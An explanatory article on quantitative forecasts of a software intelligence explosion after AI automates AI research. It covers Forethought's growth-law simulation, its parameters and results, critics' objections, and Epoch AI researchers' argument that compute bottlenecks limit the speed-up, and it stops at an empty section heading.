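# Forecasts of the size and duration of a software intelligence explosion

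## What these forecasts measure and the equation behind them

A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that AI progress is far faster than usual, even though the stock of computer chips does not grow. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic employ researchers to find better ways to train and run AI models. Once AI systems can do that research, every improvement also adds research labour, which creates a feedback loop. If a model needs half the computing power, twice as many copies can run on the same chips, and if a model is more capable, each copy does better work. The added labour then helps find the next improvement sooner, unless that improvement is too much harder to find. Much of the disagreement among forecasters is about whether the extra labour will be enough to make up for this difficulty.

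Forecasters hold the number of chips fixed to see what software could do by itself. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden call this assumption conservative because computing power will probably keep growing. Software is treated separately because AI can improve it quickly. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, while better hardware usually has to wait years for factories. AI systems do not yet run this loop without people. At Anthropic, they completed 26% of research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

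"Software" covers every source of AI progress except more computing power, or compute: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning, tools built around a model, and methods that help a model while it runs. Some software gains make existing abilities cheaper, and others add new ones. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe OpenAI's move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo as mostly the first kind and the move to GPT-4 as the second.

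Many of these forecasts start at full automation, the point at which AI can do all AI research. A company might reach that point with one slightly better AI system per researcher or with a million far better ones. Forethought therefore specifies that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, each as able as that person and thinking 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times as much research labour. It calls such systems ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation".

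The available workforce could be much larger than that. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) per day. In one benchmark, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands whom the leading companies employ, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's models, but it may cost far more at first. Forethought considers a case in which an AI system must think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people until better software reduced the cost.

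### Units of size and speed

Forecasters usually measure progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A new training method that produces the same model with half the computation doubles effective compute, even with no new chips. Because the forecast gains are large, forecasters count them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so three OOMs are a thousandfold gain and six are a millionfold. Forethought estimates that the effective compute behind AI development has recently grown about tenfold a year, which makes one OOM roughly one "year of progress".

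Forethought attributes half of recent progress to more compute and half to better software, so a year of progress from software alone equals two years of software progress at the recent pace. "Three years of progress in one year" therefore means that software improves six times as fast as before, raising effective compute a thousandfold.

The simulations behind that forecast also measure software in terms of research labour, where a doubling is an improvement worth as much as twice the number of AI copies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. Forethought shortens this to six months to allow for improvements made after the main training run. It then shortens it to three months when converting to labour, because a company can use a gain in training efficiency to train a more capable model, which helps research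 more than extra copies of the old one. On these figures, a year of recent software progress is a fourfold gain in training efficiency and a sixteenfold gain in labour. The conversion is largely guesswork, and Chan and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to combine cheaper AI and more capable AI in a single number. Two forecasts can disagree by several OOMs partly because they use different scales.

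An explosion has a total size (how much progress it yields before it stalls), a peak pace, and a duration (the time until progress slows). An explosion with a higher peak pace can still yield less total progress. A burst at ten times today's pace that ends after two months yields less than two years of progress at today's pace, while a steady pace of three times today's that lasts four years yields twelve. Progress can also be very fast without accelerating. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of ordinary progress each year, with many of the same dangers, though the curve would keep its old shape.

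### The growth law

Most of the forecasts that use an explicit equation start from one that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

dS/dt = a R^λ S^(1−β)

Here S is the level of software, dS/dt is the speed at which it improves, R is research effort, and a is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. With λ = 0.6, the value that Forethought uses, a team twice the size makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find as software improves. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by S, which gives the proportional growth rate:

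(dS/dt)/S = a R^λ S^(−β)

If β is 1, each doubling of software halves the growth rate that the same team can achieve. A team of constant size therefore slows down, and steady growth requires research effort to keep rising, just fast enough for R^λ to offset S^β. When the two balance, software grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. Economists call this ratio the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β

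r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It can therefore be measured before any AI system works as a researcher, using the growth of the human workforce and of the software it has produced. Most estimates for software are somewhat above 1.

Full automation changes what R is. The research effort now comes from AI systems, and Epoch AI sets it equal to the compute that runs them multiplied by their efficiency. With compute constant, R is simply a constant c times S. Putting cS in place of R gives:

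(dS/dt)/S = a c^λ S^(λ−β)

The exponent λ − β combines two effects of better software: it adds labour, which contributes λ, and it makes the next idea harder to find, which subtracts β. Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is greater than β (equivalently, if r is above 1), and slows down if λ is smaller. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

Forethought illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same hardware then holds two AI researchers. Everything depends on how many papers the next doubling needs. Suppose first that the number triples each time, and then that it grows only by half:

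| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, tripling | Months taken | Papers needed, growing by half | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

If the number of papers triples with each doubling, r is about 0.63 and progress fizzles. If it grows by half, r is about 1.7 and progress explodes. Ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, take seven and a half months in the exploding case and almost nineteen years in the fizzling case. If the number of papers exactly doubled each time, r would be 1 and every doubling would take two months.

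A fizzle can still be fast in its first year. In one Forethought example, r is 0.7 and software takes a month to double when full automation arrives. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. That is perhaps comparable to a year of current progress in hardware and software combined. If r is 3 instead, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

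Chan and colleagues use historical estimates of λ (1.40) and β (1.01) in the same equation, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. They start from today's pace, at which software alone doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months, and find that progress becomes ten times faster after nine doublings, or about 17 months. Their calculation leaves out any jump in speed at the moment of full automation, which would make the explosion faster, and limits on compute and data, which would make it slower.

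The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply also depends on λ. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last when λ is 1, and 90% as long when λ is 0.3. Forecasters who agree on r can therefore differ a good deal on duration.

Researchers also need compute to run experiments, and the simple version of the law ignores this. Epoch AI warns that it will overstate the case for an explosion if experiments matter and better software does little to shrink them. Forethought therefore splits research effort into two inputs, labour L and experimental compute C:

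R = L^α C^(1−α), with constants left out

Only labour grows in the loop, so λα takes the place of λ, and r becomes λα/β. Forethought's central values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give an r of 1.2, compared with 2.4 if labour were the only input. Each doubling then takes about 97% as long as the one before, so the loop accelerates only gently, and most of the speed has to come from the jump at the start. The formula also fixes how easily labour can replace compute. Under it, extra researchers always help somewhat, however little compute each of them has, and the results depend heavily on that assumption.

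The letter r usually means λ/β, but Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β. The two measures both equal 1 when λ = β and differ elsewhere. Forethought's central case, for example, is 1.2 in the usual notation and 1.05 in Ord's.

### Why the curve never reaches infinity

If r stays above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. In the exploding case of the toy model, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.125 and so on, adding up to exactly eight months, at which point software would be infinitely good. The forty-first doubling would take less than a minute, with a trillion times as many AI researchers as at the start. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is not sure that anyone in the field believes software will actually become infinitely good.

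One obstacle is a ceiling on software, because a given piece of hardware can only do so much, however good the program. Forethought notes, for example, that no software will ever get a top expert's performance out of a basic calculator. Its simulations lower r a little with each doubling of software until r reaches zero at the ceiling, which it places 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the level of software at full automation. Chan and colleagues also hold that r must eventually drop below 1, and add that some problems have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers there are.

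The time it takes to build each new AI system sets another limit. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a new system cannot contribute until someone has designed, trained and deployed it. Ord calls the time for one trip round this loop the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, even a single day, only a finite number of trips can happen before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the individual gains are. The total could become infinite by some date only if generation times shrank towards zero fast enough for their sum to converge, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely. Training runs can now take three months or more, and although better software could shorten them, he expects there to be a limit to how short they can get.

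The equation can still be useful. Exponential growth describes a population well until overcrowding sets in, and Ord argues that a curve heading for infinity could likewise fit a real explosion over many orders of magnitude before limits slow it. He also warns that some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, the average time an AI system works on one kind of task before making a mistake becomes infinite once it stops making mistakes on that kind of task, though it may still be poor at others.

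### Earlier expectations

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modeled a similar loop that ran through cheaper hardware. He supposed that computing costs halve every four years, and faster once machines join the computer scientists who bring the costs down. Starting from a machine community as large as the human one, and with spending that would initially add a tenth of that community each year, his equations reached infinity after about 11 years, or 4.6 years with ten times the spending. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and estimated instead that growth would be at least a hundredfold over the 11 years. Yudkowsky (2013),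 in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared the question to a nuclear pile, in which the reaction grows or dies out depending on whether each neutron leads to more or less than one new neutron. He expected growth, and thought the climb to superintelligence might take "months or years, or days or seconds". He expected the AI to improve its own code first, because chip factories are slow, and to reach a limit on those improvements at some point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, was uncertain about the speed but found a transition of days or weeks plausible. Forethought, which bases its forecast on the record of modern machine learning, calls that forecast more conservative.

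## Forethought's forecast of several years of progress within one year

In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden of Forethought used the growth law to simulate what would follow full automation, assuming a limit on how good software can become. They forecast that an explosion will probably (about 60%) produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and that it is somewhat unlikely (about 20%) to produce more than ten years of progress in that time. Their forecast falls between the views of people who doubt that the loop would speed up progress much and people who expect extremely fast, sustained gains. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not put much faith in its exact numbers.

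### The scenario

The simulation begins when an AI company starts using ASARA for its research. The company's compute for that research stays constant from then on. Nobody pauses the work to understand what the AI systems have built, to make sure it is safe or to assess the legal risks. Forethought also assumes that each further doubling of effective compute will improve AI abilities by as much as a doubling has in recent years.

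Davidson and Houlden had to decide how strong ASARA should be, because AI systems will pass through a range of strengths as they take over research. If the simulation began with systems that multiply research labour by only ten, the explosion would start slowly and build over several years. Growth in compute, which the model leaves out, would speed it up a great deal during that time. If the simulation began with systems that multiply labour by 100,000, much of the explosion would already have happened. ASARA's 900-fold increase lies between these extremes.

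A rough hardware estimate gives about the same number. Suppose that a company runs ASARA on 10^21 calculations per second, that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15, and that ASARA gets as much research out of each calculation as a brain does. The company could then run the equivalent of a million people. If it employs 1,000 human researchers, that is 1,000 per researcher, or roughly 30 copies thinking 30 times as fast. This assumes copies that match the company's average researcher, and copies that matched its best would contribute much more.

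### The procedure and its four inputs

The program itself has only four lines. It moves forward one doubling of software at a time, and at each step it makes these changes:

- software becomes 2 × software
- time becomes time + T
- T becomes T × 2^(p(1/r − 1))
- r becomes r − r₀/N

T is the length of the current doubling, r₀ is the value of r at full automation, and N is the number of doublings between the software at that point and the ceiling. In the program, T starts at the recent doubling time divided by the initial speed-up.

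The third line is the growth law in another form. When research needs both labour and compute, each doubling takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before. Forethought writes p for λα. Since r is λα/β, we can replace β with p/r, and the exponent becomes p/r − p, or p(1/r − 1). The parameter p measures how much additional research labour speeds up progress at a given moment. If a company doubled its research labour overnight, software would improve 2^p times as fast, or about 1.23 times as fast at p = 0.3.

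The fourth line accounts for the ceiling by lowering r by the same amount at every doubling, so r has halved when software is halfway to the ceiling (counting in doublings) and is zero at the ceiling. Forethought chose this linear decline for simplicity and says that it could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse while software is still far below the ceiling, for instance if later improvements need enormous experiments that a fixed stock of chips cannot run. They might also stay close to their current value until software is within one OOM of the ceiling.

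Forethought gives each input a range instead of a single value:

| Input | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Surveys of AI researchers and simple models |
| Returns to software research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Past growth of research effort and software, with adjustments |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | Comparison with human learning, and guesses about what lies beyond it |
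| Diminishing returns to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Judgement |

Every value in the range for the distance to the ceiling is equally likely. The other three inputs follow log-uniform distributions, so the initial speed-up, for example, is as likely to fall between 2 and 4 as between 16 and 32, since each range spans one doubling. Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence on how much researchers get in each other's way, which is one of the two factors that determine p.

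The program draws r and p independently. The paper discusses the objection that the exponents λ, α and β are the more basic quantities, so changing p while holding r fixed implicitly changes β. Forethought replies that the best evidence is about r itself, the ratio of software growth to growth in research effort. If the data show that r is 2 and p turns out to be high, β must also be high for the model to fit the data.

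### From doublings to years of progress

The program measures software progress in doublings of research labour, while the forecast is in years of overall AI progress. Software doubles four times a year on the labour scale and supplies half of AI progress, so one year of overall progress equals eight software doublings. Three years of overall progress therefore take 24 doublings, or six years of software progress at the recent pace.

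The median ceiling is 11 years of progress away, or 88 doublings of labour. A footnote in the paper converts years of progress to doublings at a rate of four a year, but those are doublings of effective compute, and the paper counts each as about two doublings of labour.

The result depends directly on the assumed share of recent progress that came from software. If that share were two thirds, a year of overall progress would equal six doublings, and the same 24 doublings would count as four years. The three-month doubling time matters less, because it sets both the starting pace and the number of doublings that count as a year of progress. If r were exactly 1 throughout, a speed-up of six would give three years of progress in one year regardless of the recent doubling time.

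### A run with every input at its median

The first doubling takes 3/8 = 0.375 months, or about 11 days. Since r is 1.2, the second takes 2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)) = 2^(−0.05) = 0.966 times as long. Then r falls by 1.2/88, to 1.186, and the third doubling takes 0.968 times as long as the second. Carrying on in this way gives the following run:

| Years of progress gained | Doublings completed | Months since full automation | r | Days for the next doubling |
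|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.7 | 1.09 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 16 | 5.0 | 0.98 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 24 | 7.3 | 0.87 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 32 | 10.3 | 0.76 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 40 | 15.1 | 0.65 | 27 |
| 6 | 48 | 26.4 | 0.55 | 79 |

Software doubles about 35 times in the first year, which amounts to 4.4 years of progress, or a little over four orders of magnitude in effective compute. The second year adds about 1.4 years of progress. After 29 months, the doubling time is back to three months, as it was before full automation, and software has made a little over six of the 11 years of progress needed to reach the ceiling.

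The feedback loop adds surprisingly little progress in this run. If software had kept improving at its initial speed, 8 times the pace before full automation, the year would have brought 4 years of progress instead of 4.4. The speed-up peaks at about 11 times. Progress stops accelerating when r drops below 1, which happens after 15 doublings, a sixth of the way to the ceiling.

Each result below comes from changing one input from this starting point. Doubling the initial speed-up halves every doubling time, so the table above works for any speed-up if the months are rescaled. A speed-up of 2 gives 1.1 years of progress in the first year, and a speed-up of 32 gives 6.7. The range for r matters more. With r at 0.4, the first year brings one year of progress, and with r at 3.6, software covers all 11 years to the ceiling. Moving the ceiling from 6 years away to 16 raises the first year's progress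 from 3.4 years to 5.2. Changing p across its whole range changes the first year's progress by less than 0.2 years either way.

### What a doubling of labour means when AI becomes more able

Research labour can double through twice as many AI researchers or through a gain in ability that helps research equally. Thirty-five doublings through numbers alone would mean 34 billion times as many AI researchers, but the model does not forecast that many copies, because most of the gain would probably come from greater ability.

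A reader on the forum LessWrong questioned this conversion. The reader argued that a few months into an explosion, the best AI systems might make advances that no number of human-level researchers could make in a month, so data on human research teams would be a poor guide. Davidson agreed that greater ability would drive most of the progress and explained that he makes the conversion in small steps. For example, if a researcher one standard deviation more able than average speeds up progress by 1.5 times, and tripling the number of researchers does the same, he treats that gain in ability as a tripling of copies. He then assumes that the next standard deviation will be worth another factor of 1.5, and so on.

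The chain relies on two assumptions that Davidson calls unrealistic. The first is that ability can still be exchanged for copies once AI systems are far better than any person. The second is that additional copies keep helping just as much however many there already are. He hopes that the two roughly cancel, because the "copies" in the later doublings mostly represent greater ability, which may well keep helping when literal copies would not. There is little evidence on whether they do, since nobody has yet observed research by systems much more able than the best people. He calls the question a big source of uncertainty in the model, one that enters through r.

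### The simulated results

Forethought repeated the calculation many times, drawing new values for the four inputs each time. This method, known as a Monte Carlo simulation, turns the ranges for the inputs into probabilities for the results:

| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

The headline figures of about 60% and 20% are rounded from these numbers. Davidson and Houlden advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

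In 43% of the runs, software gains less than three years of progress in its best year. In 39% it gains between three and ten, and in 18% it gains more than ten. Much of this variation comes from r, which starts above 1 in about 58% of draws. With r at 0.6 and the other inputs at their medians, the first year brings 1.5 years of progress, and even the highest initial speed-up, 32, raises that only to 2.4.

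A run with a high r looks quite different from the median run. With an r of 2.5, a ceiling 14 years away, and the initial speed-up and p still at 8 and 0.3, the pace at first doubles every five or six doublings of software. The first year of progress takes two months, and three years are complete after a little over three months. The next seven years of progress take about nine days. The figures for four months are not much lower than those for a year because simulated explosions that reach ten years of progress tend to get there abruptly, after a few months of fast but not extraordinary progress.

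At the peak of that run, software doubles about once an hour. The model has no minimum time for a doubling, so it doesn't account for Ord's point that each new AI system takes some time to design, train and deploy. Forethought tested a variant in which training runs have to get shorter as progress speeds up, and each of the four percentages changed by no more than two points. But that variant lets training runs become as short as the pace requires. The percentages for ten years of progress therefore include simulations that no company could carry out in practice, although a company that needed a few days for each new system might still get most of the way to the ceiling within a year.

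Gaining ten years of progress within one year requires both a high r and a distant ceiling. The ceiling is more than ten years of progress away in 60% of draws. If r starts above 1 in 58% of those draws, both conditions hold in about 35% of all draws, but only 18% of runs reach ten years. The rest fall short because r keeps falling until software reaches the ceiling. Progress begins to slow after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling if r starts at 1.2, and after 60% if r starts at 2.5. To gain ten years quickly, software therefore needs an r that starts well above 1, a ceiling well beyond ten years, or some of both. The ceiling has much less effect on the probability of gaining three years, because it is always at least six years of progress away.

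Forethought is more confident in three conclusions than in its percentages. Averaged over a year, AI progress could easily be more than three times as fast as now, could potentially be more than ten times as fast, and will not be 30 times as fast unless AI systems discover a major new paradigm. The simulation could not have contradicted the third conclusion, because it caps every run at 16 years of progress or less. On the usual scaling, 30 years of progress would require increasing effective compute by 30 OOMs, which Davidson and Houlden find less likely than a new kind of AI that improves without large increases in effective compute.

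### Starting before full automation

The main version of the model applies the whole initial speed-up at once, but AI systems will help with research before they can do all of it. If ASARA makes software progress 30 times as fast, slightly weaker systems may already have made it ten times as fast, and they will have found many of the easier improvements. Software would then be closer to the ceiling and r would be lower. Forethought warns that the main version could therefore overestimate the size of the explosion.

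It also ran a "gradual boost" variant, which starts well before full automation. AI initially adds 10% to the usual pace of software progress. The boost then grows steadily for five years, until it reaches a value drawn from the same range of 2 to 32. The model attributes this growth to rising compute, which doubles 12 times (a 4,096-fold increase) and then stays constant. The results, beside those of a run of the main version, were:

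| Progress | One year, gradual | One year, sudden | Four months, gradual | Four months, sudden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 59% | 56% | 48% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 32% | 17% | 24% | 12% |

The probability of ten years of progress in one year rises from 18% in the published main results (17% in this run) to 32% in the variant, even though the variant was meant to account for something that should make the explosion smaller. It rises because Forethought changed two inputs as well as the starting point. In the main version, Forethought lowered its median for r from 1.7 to 1.2 to allow for software progress before full automation. The variant simulates that progress directly, so it starts from a median of 1.7, with a range of 0.57 to 5.1. It also puts the ceiling three years further away, at 9 to 19 years with a median of 14, because software is less advanced at the earlier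 starting date. As a result, r starts above 1 in about 74% of draws, up from 58%, and the ceiling is more than ten years away in 90%, up from 60%. Software progress uses up some of that extra room before the boost reaches its full strength.

When a reader asked about the apparent contradiction, Davidson replied on the Forethought post that the gradual start does make the explosion slower if the inputs stay the same. Dropping the two adjustments had a larger effect than changing the model. Both versions are meant to describe the same future, but one uses a rough estimate to adjust for earlier progress and the other simulates that progress. The probability of a very large explosion is sensitive to that estimate (18% versus 32%), while the probability of at least three years of progress in one year hardly depends on it.

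### Compute, data and other things the model leaves out

A commenter on the Forethought post asked how much assuming constant compute lowers the forecast, given that companies will probably multiply their compute by two to four each year. Davidson estimated that tripling compute would make progress two to three times as fast. He expected this to shorten the explosion more than it would enlarge it, because software progress slows fairly quickly once r is below 1. He suggested that an explosion that would have produced ten years of progress in twelve months might produce them in six, but reach only about 11 years by the end of the twelve.

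He also suggested simulating a doubling of compute by doubling the initial speed-up. In the median run, that raises the first year's progress from 4.4 to 5.9 years. The effect is larger here than in his example because the median run is still far from its ceiling at the end of the first year. This calculation includes only the faster research. New chips would also add to effective compute directly.

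The forecast may be too high because of how it treats data. Its definition of software includes training data, and another commenter observed that much recent progress came from using up existing text, such as the internet and books. More AI researchers could not find another source of existing text like the internet. Davidson called the lack of careful thinking about data one of the biggest weaknesses of his model, and of most thinking about intelligence explosions. AI systems would have to produce data themselves, for example by building virtual environments to practise in or by recording how they solved difficult tasks. He doubted that they would find anything as easy to use as the internet. But he pointed out that internet text is poorly suited to teaching AI systems important practical tasks, and that abundant AI labour could produce training material aimed at the skills that most need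 improving.

Forethought assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving abilities as much as it used to. It considers this arguably aggressive, because companies may have to spend a lot of compute on producing good data, which they did not have to do in the past. The assumption could also be too cautious if AI researchers find designs that improve faster with scale.

The model does not describe how AI systems would make their discoveries. It represents ability as a single number and does not separate better training from improvements made afterwards, or more efficient AI from more capable AI. It also assumes smooth trends. Progress might stall soon after full automation because current methods stop yielding gains, or superhuman AI systems might find a new paradigm that makes past trends irrelevant. The simulation includes neither possibility, so Davidson and Houlden expect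 it to underestimate the chances of both very small and very large explosions.

### Objections to the precision of the forecast, and later changes

One commenter argued that the Forethought paper looks far more rigorous than its evidence justifies, and that its formulas and simulations might lead casual readers to think the result rests on more than guesswork. The commenter's main example was the distance to the ceiling. The paper estimates, for instance, that better training data could make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient as it is in people, and the commenter asked why the factor couldn't be three thousand or three million. Another reader added that the model is so simple that its results depend almost entirely on its inputs, and that the least certain input determines whether the model predicts slightly better software engineering or godlike machines.

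Davidson defended the use of an explicit model, arguing that four lines of code leave little room for hidden interactions. Readers can also replace the stated assumptions with their own in an online version and see what changes. He said the paper contains some evidence about the size of an explosion. The data leave a real possibility that r is already below 1, in which case progress would slow from the start. Ten years of progress would also require efficiency gains of about ten orders of magnitude, far more than machine learning has achieved so far, so r could well fall below 1 before then.

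He conceded more about the ceiling on improvement, accepting that the true uncertainty is much larger than his simulation allows and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. He had chosen the range by asking various people how much room for improvement they saw beyond the human brain, then having others review the answers.

Davidson then removed the word "exactly" from the paper's stated aim of evaluating exactly how dramatic the explosion would be. The paper now states near the start that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence the results. A commenter also found an arithmetic mistake in the estimate of how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of human learning. The individual gains added up to 14 OOMs at the high end, not 12 as the paper had stated. The text now gives the correct total, but the simulation still uses 10 because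 Forethought regards the full sum as extremely high and suspects that some of the gains overlap.

To see how much this choice matters, Davidson reran the model with a high end of 16 OOMs instead of 10, which extends the distance to the ceiling to as much as 22 years of progress. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, from about 15%, and the chance of 15 years of progress within four months rose from almost zero to about 10%. The higher value seemed too high to him, though he thought it was reasonable to use, and he left the published results unchanged.

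## Epoch AI researchers' forecast of a short, modest speed-up

Forethought's simulation assumes that extra researchers always speed up progress somewhat, even if the company adds no chips. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reject that assumption in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 article in Epoch AI's newsletter. They argue that AI research needs experiments as well as researchers, so a feedback loop that adds only researchers soon runs short of computing power. If compute is as hard to replace in AI research as machinery is in American factories, they expect the loop to die out before software becomes ten times as efficient.

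Researchers usually cannot work out in advance which changes to an AI system will help, so they have to train models to find out, which takes compute. Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 experiments a month. A million AIs doing research could choose those experiments more carefully than the present staff and write better code for them, but the company would still get only 1,000 results a month. Ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last. Once the AIs have made every experiment as informative as it can be, progress slows. New chips would raise the limit, but AI could speed up their production only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably in many other industries.

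Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that their evidence is of low quality. Among several kinds of software, they found that AI had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but they acknowledge that it cannot show whether labour could replace experiments. They also note that software libraries and AI coding tools have already automated much of the programming in research without any dramatic acceleration. They knew of no good estimate of how strong the bottleneck is in AI research, so they used one from manufacturing.

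### The cap on speed when the number of chips is fixed

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to describe how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of machinery and firms respond by using 7% more machinery per worker, σ is 0.7. The economists Oberfield and Raval estimated that value for US manufacturing in 2014, and Erdil and Barnett apply it to AI research. Forethought's formula sets σ to 1. A more general formula allows any constant value:

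R = [α L^ρ + (1 − α) C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

L is research labour and C is compute for experiments, both measured as multiples of their present levels, so research effort R equals 1 today. α is the weight on labour. If σ is 1, ρ (rho) is 0 and the formula becomes Forethought's R = L^α C^(1−α). If σ is 0.7, ρ is about −0.43, which Davidson rounds to −0.4 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), where he sets out the argument in full before replying to it.

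When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as L grows. At ρ = −0.4, a thousand times as much labour reduces it from 1 to 0.06, and with unlimited labour it vanishes. If compute stays at its present level, this leaves:

R = (1 − α)^(1/ρ)

With equal weights on labour and compute, R can therefore never exceed 0.5^(1/ρ), which is 32 at ρ = −0.2 and about 6 at ρ = −0.4. Davidson treats R as the pace of software progress. On that reading, if ρ is −0.4, a company that added unlimited superintelligent researchers today would improve its software at most about six times as fast. He has heard that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at between roughly 2 and 100 times.

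Raising R to the power λ, Forethought's allowance for duplicated work, lowers the cap from 32 to 8 at ρ = −0.2 and from 6 to about 3 at ρ = −0.4. Labour may also have less than half the weight. A company that spends its money well will spend on each input in proportion to its contribution, and one estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a leading model. With a weight of one third on labour, and without the λ adjustment, the caps are 7.6 and 2.8 respectively.

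### From a cap on speed to a limit on size

The cap limits how fast progress can go. How far it goes before slowing depends on labour's weight, which falls as labour becomes more plentiful. In the loop, a 1% improvement in software adds 1% to labour, which raises R by w%, where w is labour's current weight. With equal weights at the start:

w = L^ρ / (L^ρ + 1)

At first, L is 1 and w is one half. The changing weight w takes the place of the fixed α in r = λα/β, so returns at any later point are 2rw, where r is their value at the start. They drop to 1 once labour has grown by a factor of:

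L = (2r − 1)^(−1/ρ)

With ρ = −0.4 and Forethought's central r of 1.2, this factor is 1.4^2.5, or about 2.3. If r starts at 3 it is 5^2.5, or about 56. Other values of ρ give very different answers:

| ρ | σ | Cap on R, equal weights | Gain in labour before progress stops accelerating, r = 1.2 | Same, r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.4-fold | 5-fold |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 2.3-fold | 56-fold |
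| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 5.4-fold | 3,100-fold |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 29-fold | 10 million-fold |
| 0 | 1 | none | no limit | no limit |

Davidson was not sure how Erdil and Barnett arrived at "less than an order of magnitude". At ρ = −0.4, the formula gives a gain that small for any r below about 1.8. That limit rises to about 3.6 if we measure the gain in effective compute, because Forethought counts each doubling of effective compute as two doublings of labour. The 56-fold gain in labour is about a 7.5-fold gain in effective compute.

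The acceleration is also weak. With λ = 0.6 and ρ = −0.4, the pace peaks 2% above its starting level if r is 1.2 and 44% above it if r is 3.

These figures assume that labour and compute have equal weights at the moment of full automation. If they have equal weights today, the loop is weaker, because full automation multiplies labour by 900 on Forethought's definition. At ρ = −0.4, that cuts labour's weight from 50% to 6% before the loop begins. Returns then start at 0.15 instead of 1.2, so progress slows from the start.

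The next table shows the results of the growth law with these weights and Forethought's central values. The first-year figure for ρ = 0 comes from Forethought's median run, which includes a ceiling on software. The other two rows don't include the ceiling.

| ρ | Labour's weight after the 900-fold increase | Returns at the start | Initial speed-up | Years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
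| 0 | 50% | 1.2 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| −0.2 | 20% | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| −0.4 | 6% | 0.15 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

At ρ = −0.4, software progress returns to its old pace after about eleven months, having added just under one order of magnitude of effective compute. At the old pace, twelve months would have brought half a year of progress, so full automation adds surprisingly little. Even at ρ = −0.2, which is above nearly all the economic estimates, the loop never accelerates. With Forethought's central value of r, it accelerates at full automation only if ρ is above about −0.05.

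### Estimates from four AI companies

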